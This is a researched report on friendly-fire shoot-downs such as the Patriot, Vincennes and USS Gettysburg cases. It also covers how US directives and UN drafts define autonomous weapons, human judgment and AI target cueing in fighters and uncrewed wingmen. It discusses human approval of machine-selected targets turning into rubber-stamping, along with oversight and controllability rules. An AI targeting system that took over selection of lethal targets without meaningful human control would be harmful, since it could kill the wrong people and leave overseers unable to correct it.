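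On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The human role is less clear than in the Tornado case. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the battery was set to fire automatically, but its launchers were on standby. When the apparent missile approached, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready, and the system fired once they did. On this account, people accepted the false classification, but nobody gave a separate command to attack.

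A 2005 report on the Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the system as largely automatic and said the Army trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to occur, and an operator who encountered one had probably never seen one before.

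### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system connected its radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and answering with a civilian transponder code. Several crew members had believed it was descending toward the ship, and one operator had linked it to a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters.

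The military code probably came from another aircraft. Investigators thought the operator had left the interrogation equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft, after Flight 655 had taken off. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they interpreted later information to fit that identification. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

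Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, while his ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. The airliner did not respond to radio warnings. But the captain of the nearby frigate Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat, so a different decision was possible.

The displays were partly to blame, even though their data were correct. The large screens in front of the senior officers did not show altitude. To tell whether the airliner was climbing or descending, someone had to read its altitude from a smaller display, remember the number and compare it with the next reading. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays.

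General advice to trust or distrust the machine would have been wrong in one of these two cases. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had trusted their system less, but the cruiser's crew might have spared the passengers on Flight 655 by following their system's data more closely.

### Two Black Hawks, identified by eye

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (The War Zone, *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*). The F-15 pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone and did not expect to meet friendly helicopters there.

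According to the Air Force's accident investigation, the pilots interrogated the helicopters electronically but did not get a lasting friendly reply. The helicopters were using the transponder code for flights outside the zone. The pilots also reported the contact to a radar aircraft. Its controllers had followed the Black Hawks earlier that morning, but nobody on board told the pilots that the contact might be friendly.

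The lead pilot then flew close enough to see the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq operated. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on short wings, which made them look more like Hinds to a pilot passing above at high speed. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied, meaning only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader thought he had also identified them as Hinds.

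Haste contributed little to this error. Several minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile launches, and slow helicopters posed little danger to the fighters. The pilots could see the target directly and had the authority to hold fire. No software had labelled the helicopters hostile. Flying closer to look is one of the best checks available to an F-35 pilot, but it can fail, as it did here.

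### USS Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Gettysburg was defending the carrier in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

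A year later the Navy published its 152-page investigation, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets had been tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly" and that the ship then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The public accounts do not describe a computer declaring the jets hostile. The main technical failure was that the systems meant to mark them as friendly did not work reliably.

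The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several failures. The ship's transponder interrogation system broke down intermittently, sometimes showing old data or failing to match replies with other tracking data. The people on watch did not know it was faulty. Link 16, the datalink that would have reported the jets' positions and identities, had been losing its connection for days. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

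Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that their own systems were working, so they had reason to treat a contact that sent no friendly signal as a threat. Ralston's likelihood ratio shows how much the strength of that evidence depends on the equipment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missile never sends a friendly reply and that only 2 percent of friendly jets fail to send one when everything works. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault causes the ship to miss the replies of 80 percent of friendly jets, silence is only 1.25 times as likely from a missile. People who don't know about the fault can therefore reason sensibly and still be badly wrong.

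Investigators nevertheless thought the crew could have prevented the attack. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time but did not challenge the mistake forcefully. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The admiral would have had to act quickly, since both launches took place within about a minute. The battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

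Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it months before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator on the Gettysburg received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier also said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but was not insistent enough. If this is right, several people knew the jet was friendly, but the information never reached the captain in a form that made him stop.

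Eyer also writes that, with the strike group under attack, the ships' task was to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a silent transponder or a lost datalink message can be enough to make an aircraft a target. The rules in the invented F-35 engagement instead require the pilot to positively identify a contact as an enemy.

### How the crews fared against the five conditions

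The table compares the four cases for which an inquiry's findings are public in some detail.

| | Tornado, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Black Hawks, 1994 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the equipment showed | A hostile missile | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | No lasting friendly reply | Unknown contacts |
| What would have exposed the mistake | A wider picture from headquarters, or a short wait | Reading the altitude twice | A warning from the radar aircraft, or a better look | Friendly data held elsewhere in the ship or strike group |
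| Time available | About a minute | Under five minutes | Several minutes | No public figure for the captain |
| Source of the wrong identification | Overly broad software criteria | Misread and misattributed data | The pilots' own eyes | Failed systems and false assumptions |

All of these crews had the authority to hold fire, but orders and training made this harder for some than for others. The Patriot crew had learned to engage early, while the F-15 pilots could have stayed near the helicopters longer without much danger.

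Relevant information existed in every case, but it was not always available to the person who decided. The Gettysburg investigators said the captain's decision was wrong given "the totality of information available". They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. An investigator can use information held elsewhere on the ship to conclude that the mistake was avoidable, but that information helps the person deciding only if it arrives in time and stands out from everything else.

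More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but extra time helps only people who use it to look for evidence against their first impression. It was less useful to the Vincennes crew, who became surer of their misidentification as the minutes passed. The F-15 pilots had the easiest conditions of all and still misidentified their targets.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg also did not understand their systems' limits. The Patriot operators had not trained on how a friendly aircraft could meet the system's criteria for classifying a target as a missile, and the Gettysburg watchstanders did not know that their interrogation equipment was faulty.

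These cases can't show whether humans reject most wrong identifications or almost none, because inquiries examine the occasions when someone fired at the wrong object and usually ignore those when a crew noticed a false label and held fire. Even in the Gettysburg case, the published accounts do not explain why the ship held fire after targeting a third Super Hornet. The cases also can't show whether software or the human eye makes more mistakes.

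### Who took the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame instead, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

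The idea fits a shoot-down only if the blame falls mainly on the person nearest to the weapon and that person had little control. The Tornado case meets only the second requirement. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, saw a false symbol and had poor communications, but the Board of Inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the Tornado's own transponder. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

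Investigators of the Vincennes shoot-down attributed the mistake mainly to people and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. This resembles Elish's pattern, especially since the screens had made the airliner's climb hard to see. But the captain had considerable control over the decision, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

The Air Force court-martialled only one person over the Black Hawk shoot-down, an officer who supervised controllers on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him. The Air Force tried neither of the F-15 pilots who had fired the missiles. It had charged one of them but dropped the charges.

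The Gettysburg's captain is the best candidate for a moral crumple zone. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators blamed him most heavily and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Eyer had warned of a habit of offering a "sacrificial captain" to prevent questions about wider problems. There were wider problems in this case. Navy officials later said that the fault in the interrogation system affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

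Investigators criticised people besides the captain, up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. The captain's departure is weak evidence of punishment, because Air Force Times says only that he was "relieved", a word the Navy also uses for a routine handover. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary ceremony after almost two years in command. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell who was punished most severely.

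Elish's claim therefore describes a real risk better than it predicts the findings of military inquiries. In these cases, investigators often spread the blame widely, which can leave nobody answerable for the deaths. Who should bear legal responsibility is a separate question from whom an inquiry criticises.

### From a crew to a lone pilot

Crews on ships and in batteries divide the work, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter works alone. On the Vincennes, a false report passed from one person to another until it reached the captain. An F-35 pilot reads the display directly, so the same mistake is less likely to happen inside the cockpit. The Gettysburg investigators criticised the crew for failing to speak up, but a lone pilot has to rely on a controller or another aircraft to object by radio.

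The pilot may also risk less by holding fire. A Patriot battery can't get out of the way of an incoming missile, and a cruiser protecting a carrier can't simply leave. A fighter can often turn away, wait or look again, although the pilot may lose the advantage or expose someone else to attack. The Patriot crew's reasons for firing early therefore apply to the pilot in the invented engagement only once the contact is close enough to threaten the patrol.

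It is harder to compare how the two kinds of crew would notice a broken sensor. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg had seen the interrogation system fail before, and some could have warned the next watch. In an F-35, fusion may hide the loss of one source because the track still looks complete. The pilot needs a clear sign that the source is missing, because the lack of a reply looks much the same whether the receiver is broken or the aircraft is an enemy.

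A March 2026 incident may offer more direct evidence about pilots. Three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Central Command declined to comment on its role. The War Zone considered it highly improbable that a pilot would mistake F-15Es for Iranian aircraft three times, especially at close range. No official findings have yet explained what happened.

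On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. In its preliminary statement, the command did not say what type of aircraft was responsible, how the F-16 was identified or what the attacking aircraft's displays showed. A full investigation is under way.

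## How a pilot's weapon release differs from an autonomous engagement

In 2003, two Patriot batteries each shot down a friendly aircraft after misidentifying it. One crew chose to fire at the track that turned out to be a Tornado, while the battery that hit the F/A-18 seems to have fired by itself. Current US policy would classify the first engagement as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, and the second as autonomous because the machine did.

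An F-35 pilot who fires at a red diamond has selected the target, as the people who attacked the Tornado did, so the engagement is not autonomous. This distinction determines which rules apply to the aircraft, but not how much the pilot contributed, because a person can select a target based on a label they never examined.

### Three definitions

The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers armed aircraft with crews aboard as well as drones, and it defines three kinds of weapon system:

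- A semi-autonomous system should, once activated, attack only those individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

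A weapon is semi-autonomous only if a person chooses the target beforehand. A supervised system is a type of autonomous weapon, even though a person can stop it.

The Department of Defense requires the operator of a semi-autonomous system to keep control over which targets are selected. Software may do almost everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, ranking the selected ones, choosing when to fire and guiding the weapon to the target. The F-35 clearly fits this description, and it would still fit if its pilot fired at every contact marked as hostile with a red diamond.

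Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares this with definitions from two other bodies. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". Under its 2015 definition, selecting a target included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it.

The other definition comes from a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening. The system still counts as autonomous if a person describes the possible targets in advance, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack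 determine "the specific target or group of targets".

All three definitions therefore depend on who selects the target, but governments have not agreed on what counts as selecting. In 2018 Britain told the expert group that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, can detect targets that fit parameters set by its controller but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. Yet the gun searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement, which makes it autonomous under the US definition.

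The UN group has also changed its wording repeatedly. In 2019 it referred to the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target. A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". The group removed "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. These edits matter because if a system must perform all three functions to count as autonomous, it can fall outside the definition when a person performs one of them. Sari reports the objection that a state could then have someone rubber-stamp whatever targets the machine proposes, and the system would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

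The June draft does not clearly close this gap, because its effect depends on what "determines" means. A pilot who questions a controller and then fires has determined the target, but it is unclear whether a pilot who glances at a red symbol and fires has done so. The same uncertainty exists in the US manual that lets a pilot fire on a group he or she "determines" to be hostile.

### Why selection has more than one author

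Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that the trouble comes from treating target selection as a single act. In military practice, it is a series of steps, each of which narrows the pool of possible targets.

NATO's procedure for planned attacks begins when the alliance's governing political council approves the kinds of target that commanders may consider. Staff then put possible targets on a candidate list, gather information about them and check its quality. Reviewers assess whether each one is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Some candidates end up on a no-strike list or a restricted list. Commanders rank the rest and approve some of them, and the crew sent to attack must still positively identify the target.

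When a target appears unexpectedly, as in most air combat, people apply the same kinds of criteria faster and less formally. The hypothetical engagement off the coast is an example. Someone wrote rules limiting attacks to enemy military aircraft, planners chose the conditions for an intercept, the software sorted the contacts, and the pilot picked one.

Lockheed Martin's Frey explained sensor fusion using the example of a sky with 35 other aircraft. Suppose that 15 of them are beyond a border the pilot may not fire across. The software marks four of the remaining 20 as hostile, and the pilot fires at one of them. Of the 34 aircraft that were not attacked, the border rule excluded 15, the software 16 and the pilot three. If the software had marked only one aircraft as hostile, the pilot's only choice would have been whether to fire at it.

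Numbers like these show why "the pilot selected the target" is an incomplete description. They don't measure how important each role was, because the pilot could have saved any of the four by refusing to fire, and the software could not fire at anything.

The word "identify" has the same problem. Sari finds five meanings for it in the UN debates: detecting an object, confirming that it is the particular object a weapon was sent to attack, matching it to a stored profile, building that profile beforehand, and classifying the object in law as a military objective. In an F-35, the sensors and software detect objects and match them to profiles, while laboratory staff build the library of profiles. People are responsible for the legal classification, though a pilot may simply infer it from the colour of the symbol on the display.

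Sari distinguishes three roles a weapon could have in selection. It could run the whole process from discovery to approval, which Sari considers unrealistic for now because even headquarters with far more computing power have automated only parts of it. It could attack one object that people have already chosen, without selecting anything itself. Or people could choose a category, such as a type of vehicle, and send the weapon to find members of it.

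Even in the last arrangement, the one that matters legally, people have done part of the selecting by choosing the category, writing the profile and setting the boundaries of the search. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. It is more useful to ask which of these tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine.

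Sari would therefore drop "identify" from the definition and let "select" cover the whole process. This makes it harder to keep a weapon outside the definition by giving a person one small step. But it doesn't establish how much of the process a person must perform, so it leaves open whether a step as small as a pilot's approval is enough.

In an air engagement, the most informative step is the choice of the individual target, because commanders and planners can decide in advance only on kinds of target. This step also matters in law, because the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack.

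### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

This directive sets the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and applies it to the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Many people take the standard to mean that a person must approve every attack. A Pentagon official made a similar claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

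The directive's published text contains no such requirement. If it did, US forces could not have weapons that meet its definition of autonomous, and it would not need a procedure for approving them. Under that procedure, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

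Human judgement can instead come earlier. A commander might choose the area, the length of the attack and the kinds of target, then activate the weapon. The Department of Defense requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operators intended, or else stop or get more input. The commander has judged that attacks of a certain kind are acceptable in a certain place, but has not judged any individual attack.

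The United States deliberately left the standard open. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. There is a good argument for this flexibility. If twelve missiles are due to hit a ship within a minute, its crew has five seconds to approve each shot, and requiring approval would probably add little but delay. Firing over an empty sea also calls for different precautions from firing into a sky full of airliners.

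The drawback is that a standard with no fixed content is hard to fail. Two officials could look at the same cockpit and disagree about whether the level of judgement is appropriate, and the wording of the standard would not settle it. One might accept the design because the pilot has the authority to refuse, while the other might object that the pilot has nothing to base a refusal on.

It is also a design standard, so an aircraft can meet it by allowing the pilot to exercise judgement, even if the pilot never does. The Department of Defense also requires that operators can easily understand the controls and get "transparent feedback on system status", and that their services train them in what the system can and cannot do. Such feedback would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that their interrogation equipment was faulty.

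Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised autonomous ones, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles. A new AI model that identifies contacts for an F-35 pilot, like the one from the Nevada flight, would not need the three officials' approval as long as the pilot still selects the target, though it would go through ordinary testing and legal review. The exemption makes sense if the pilot's selection is a real safeguard. But if the pilot approves whatever the model labels hostile, the model has much the same influence on who dies as it would in an autonomous weapon, without the senior review.

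### Who picks the individual object?

#### A missile fired at a tracked aircraft

When a pilot selects one track and fires a radar-guided missile at it, the missile only has to reach the target the pilot chose. The missile is semi-autonomous under the US definition, and the June draft would not count it as an autonomous weapon.

The classification is the same if the track is an airliner that the software has misidentified, because the pilot still chose that object, even though he was wrong about what it was. A person can therefore select a target while relying on a machine to identify it, so a rule about who selects cannot prevent the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew.

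#### A missile that locks on after launch

Some missiles leave the aircraft before their own sensor, called a seeker, has found anything. Such a missile flies toward the target's expected position, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds there. Engineers call the region the seeker can search at that moment its acquisition basket.

The Department of Defense counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the basket holds only the targets an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile.

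If the datalink to the missile fails 20 seconds before the missile's radar switches on, a target fighter flying at 500 knots could be up to 2.8 nautical miles from its last reported position when the radar starts searching. If an airliner is passing through the same area, the radar may detect both aircraft or only the airliner, and the missile may home in on the airliner even though the pilot chose the fighter.

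The missile is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because its users meant it to hit the object they had selected. But a pilot who fires it into a crowded area without a reliable track leaves more of the choice of target to the seeker. Sari similarly argues that if a crew widens the launch conditions until the seeker may select any target in a class, the weapon begins to resemble an autonomous one.

#### A weapon sent against any matching radar

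An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal. If a pilot fires it at a particular air defence radar, the pilot has chosen the target, and the missile uses the signal to hit it more accurately.

The Israeli Harpy is a drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. Its operators choose the area it searches and the library of hostile radar signals it uses. The Harpy compares each signal it detects with that library and attacks the source of a match without human approval, so the operators don't choose the particular radar. Just Security dates this capability to the early 1990s and describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

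A faulty library entry could mislead either a Harpy or an F-35, but an F-35 pilot with other evidence might still catch the mistake.

The distinction can also blur when an autonomous weapon has only one possible target. Suppose intelligence officers know of exactly one radar of a certain type in the area. Operators who send a Harpy against that type have in effect picked the individual radar. If a second one switches on during the flight, the Harpy makes the choice, although nobody has changed the weapon or its orders. Under the US definition, a general class or a specific type of target is not a "specific target group", however few members it has, so the weapon's classification does not change when the second radar appears.

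#### An AI that cues the shot

Software can also signal when the pilot should fire. The Department of Defense lists cueing targets and timing the shot among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. In the simplest case, the pilot still chooses which track to attack, and the software then calculates when the missile is most likely to hit.

The case is harder when the software also chooses the track and then prompts the pilot to shoot. If the pilot presses the button, an operator has formally selected the target, though perhaps only in the way that a person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on does.

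Test flights of an AI agent called Centaur in 2025 raised the question of whether the pilot decides to fire or only approves the machine's recommendation. The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence software company Helsing put Centaur in a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter, and tested it on three flights between 28 May and 3 June with a pilot aboard. Centaur flew the aircraft through manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and, in Saab's words, "cued the pilot to fire". Some reports referred to "fire commands" instead.

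The two phrases may describe the same event. A cue is a prompt that the pilot can ignore. A "fire command" could be an instruction to the pilot, in effect a forceful cue, or an electronic signal that launches a weapon. Only the signal would release the weapon without the pilot acting, and Saab's wording suggests a prompt.

A launch signal would not show whether the engagement was autonomous. If the pilot had already designated the opponent and left only the timing to Centaur, the engagement would still be semi-autonomous under the US definition. To classify the system, an outsider would need to know who designated the target, whether Centaur could switch to another one, and whether anything physically prevented a launch without the pilot's action.

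The flights were also easier for the pilot because everyone knew what the opponent was. In the last flight it was a real Gripen D, an older version of the same fighter, so the pilot did not have to work out whether the cue pointed at an enemy or an airliner. A good result shows that the AI can reach a firing position and recognise it, but gives little evidence of whether a pilot would refuse a cue to shoot at the wrong aircraft.

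The US Air Force tests AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Reports in August 2026 said that AI had flown 27 intercepts in it. In an intercept, one aircraft moves into position to inspect, escort or attack another. An AI that flies an intercept well does work that a pilot used to do, but it has not necessarily chosen which aircraft to intercept or whether to shoot. It could do all of the flying without having any control over the weapons.

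#### An uncrewed wingman

An uncrewed wingman is an armed drone that flies with a crewed fighter. The same aircraft can fall into different categories depending on the order it receives:

| Order to the wingman | Who picks the individual aircraft | US category |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this track | The person giving the order | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack the four aircraft in this formation | That person picks the group, and the wingman chooses the sequence | Semi-autonomous |
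| Find fighters of this type, and ask before each shot | The wingman proposes and a person approves | Semi-autonomous, if approving counts as selecting |
| Attack any fighter of this type in this area for 30 minutes | The wingman | Autonomous |
| The same, while a person watches and can call it off | The wingman | Operator-supervised autonomous |

Even the order to attack a formation can become unclear if the formation scatters. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Four fighters could scatter much faster, and the wingman would then have to identify which of the aircraft it detects are the original four.

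A wingman may be able to switch between the semi-autonomous and autonomous categories without being rebuilt. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage. The Altius could therefore be an autonomous weapon, but it operates as a semi-autonomous one by choice. Under US review rules, a system with both kinds of mode needs the same senior approval as a purely autonomous one.

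Supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones against materiel targets are exempt from the senior review, which could matter for wingmen. The corresponding exemption for ships and bases with people on them covers only defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks, but the one for drones lacks that limit. A wingman that shot down missiles aimed at itself would probably qualify, but it is less clear how much further its self-defence could go without senior approval.

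Public statements about who will authorise the weapons on US wingmen are fairly general. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A and told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft use weapons. Oversight could mean approving each target or watching the wingman and being ready to stop it, and the table places these on opposite sides of its dividing line.

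Approving each target is the stricter arrangement, but it may be harder for the pilot of the crewed fighter than firing their own missile. The uncrewed wingman may be many miles ahead and report a contact that the fighter's sensors cannot detect. The pilot would then have little other evidence for judging the report. If several wingmen sent requests at once, the pilot would also have less attention for each one.

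### Should the targeting software count as the weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the analysis should start with software, not with a missile or a drone as in all these examples. Software now combines sensor data, assigns targets and works out what to strike and when. On this argument, the lethal decision is made in that software, and the drone only carries it out.

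The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does without an operator. If software in a headquarters can select a target and direct a weapon to hit it without a person, it performs the same functions as a Harpy. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can do this, whether it is inside a munition or commanding one from elsewhere. Otherwise, it argues, the most important part of the system would not be subject to the testing and accountability that apply to the munition.

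The proposal may change less for the F-35 than it seems to. Sari notes that armed forces usually understand a weapon system to include the sensors and computers the weapon needs to work. The UN draft likewise refers to weapons together with "functionally integrated technological components". Fusion software aboard a fighter is therefore probably part of the weapon system already. The proposal departs further from the usual understanding for software such as Maven, which helps US headquarters find targets and has no weapon attached to it.

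CSIS also proposes two different scopes. Its definition covers software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, but it adds that the directive should apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. The broader scope would cover the F-35's identification software, and possibly the tool that labels new radar signals for it. The choice between the two matters more to the pilot than the general idea does, because only the broader one would cover software that recommends and leaves the release to a person.

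Sari distinguishes more firmly between decision-support software and autonomous weapons. Decision-support software produces assessments and recommendations, and a person always makes at least one decision before its output leads to any physical effect, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force itself. But Sari acknowledges that decision-support software can reduce an operator's role to confirmation.

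Just Security would keep the Pentagon's categories and make them more precise. It argues that the definitions rightly recognize that a weapon's status depends on how armed forces choose to use it as well as on what it can do. It wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. It also accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of systems, which could strain definitions that focus on the individual weapon. It therefore disagrees with CSIS less than the titles of the two articles suggest.

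Keeping the categories separate is useful in practice. If every program that ranks targets counted as an autonomous weapon, the term would cover the Harpy, an F-35 and an analyst's laptop, and would no longer distinguish weapons that attack objects nobody has looked at. But the current distinction also has a drawback, because it gives armed forces and manufacturers a reason to keep a person's approval in the process even when that approval changes nothing.

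A compromise would leave recommendation software outside the definition of an autonomous weapon but review it more strictly when its users rarely have other evidence. The strictness of the review would then depend on how much the software influences the choice of target. Reclassifying the software would not by itself give the pilot better sensors or more time to decide.

### The rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, although it may have revised the policy without releasing the text. The 2023 definitions are therefore the latest that the public can read.

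The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but also for systems that respect the chain of command and that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system when necessary. Correction may come too late for a missile already on its way to an airliner, so this requirement is weaker than requiring a human choice before each launch. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the relevant guidance will probably stay secret.

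In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He asked the same about targeting recommendations. The second question is important because a recommendation can lead to a friendly-fire death even when a person fires the weapon.

The Pentagon has reportedly changed its targeting doctrine too. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by Bloomberg, describes a doctrine under which AI would play a more important role in choosing what to strike. Its headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. A more important role could mean anything from sorting images to proposing each target, so the article is not good evidence that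 people will stop selecting targets.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials now have deadlines for working out the details. The command could speed up the purchase and use of autonomous weapons without changing who may authorise an attack.

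Congress has so far done more about disclosure than about defining human control. Under a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive's requirements. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The Pentagon would therefore have to disclose a decision to skip the senior review, but the provision would not cover a semi-autonomous aircraft that never needed that review.

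The Senate's defence bill for the following year goes further, and would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill uses the Pentagon's phrase without defining it, so a pilot's quick approval might satisfy the law as easily as it satisfies the policy.

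Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft identification experiments, worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology, and that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still saw a use for legislation that would put humans at the centre of decisions about force. A later administration could rewrite a directive more easily than a law.

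The Pentagon has also tried to stop its suppliers from setting their own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a policy that requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The association also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Because those weapons select their own targets, such safeguards would not necessarily cover a model that recommends targets to a pilot.

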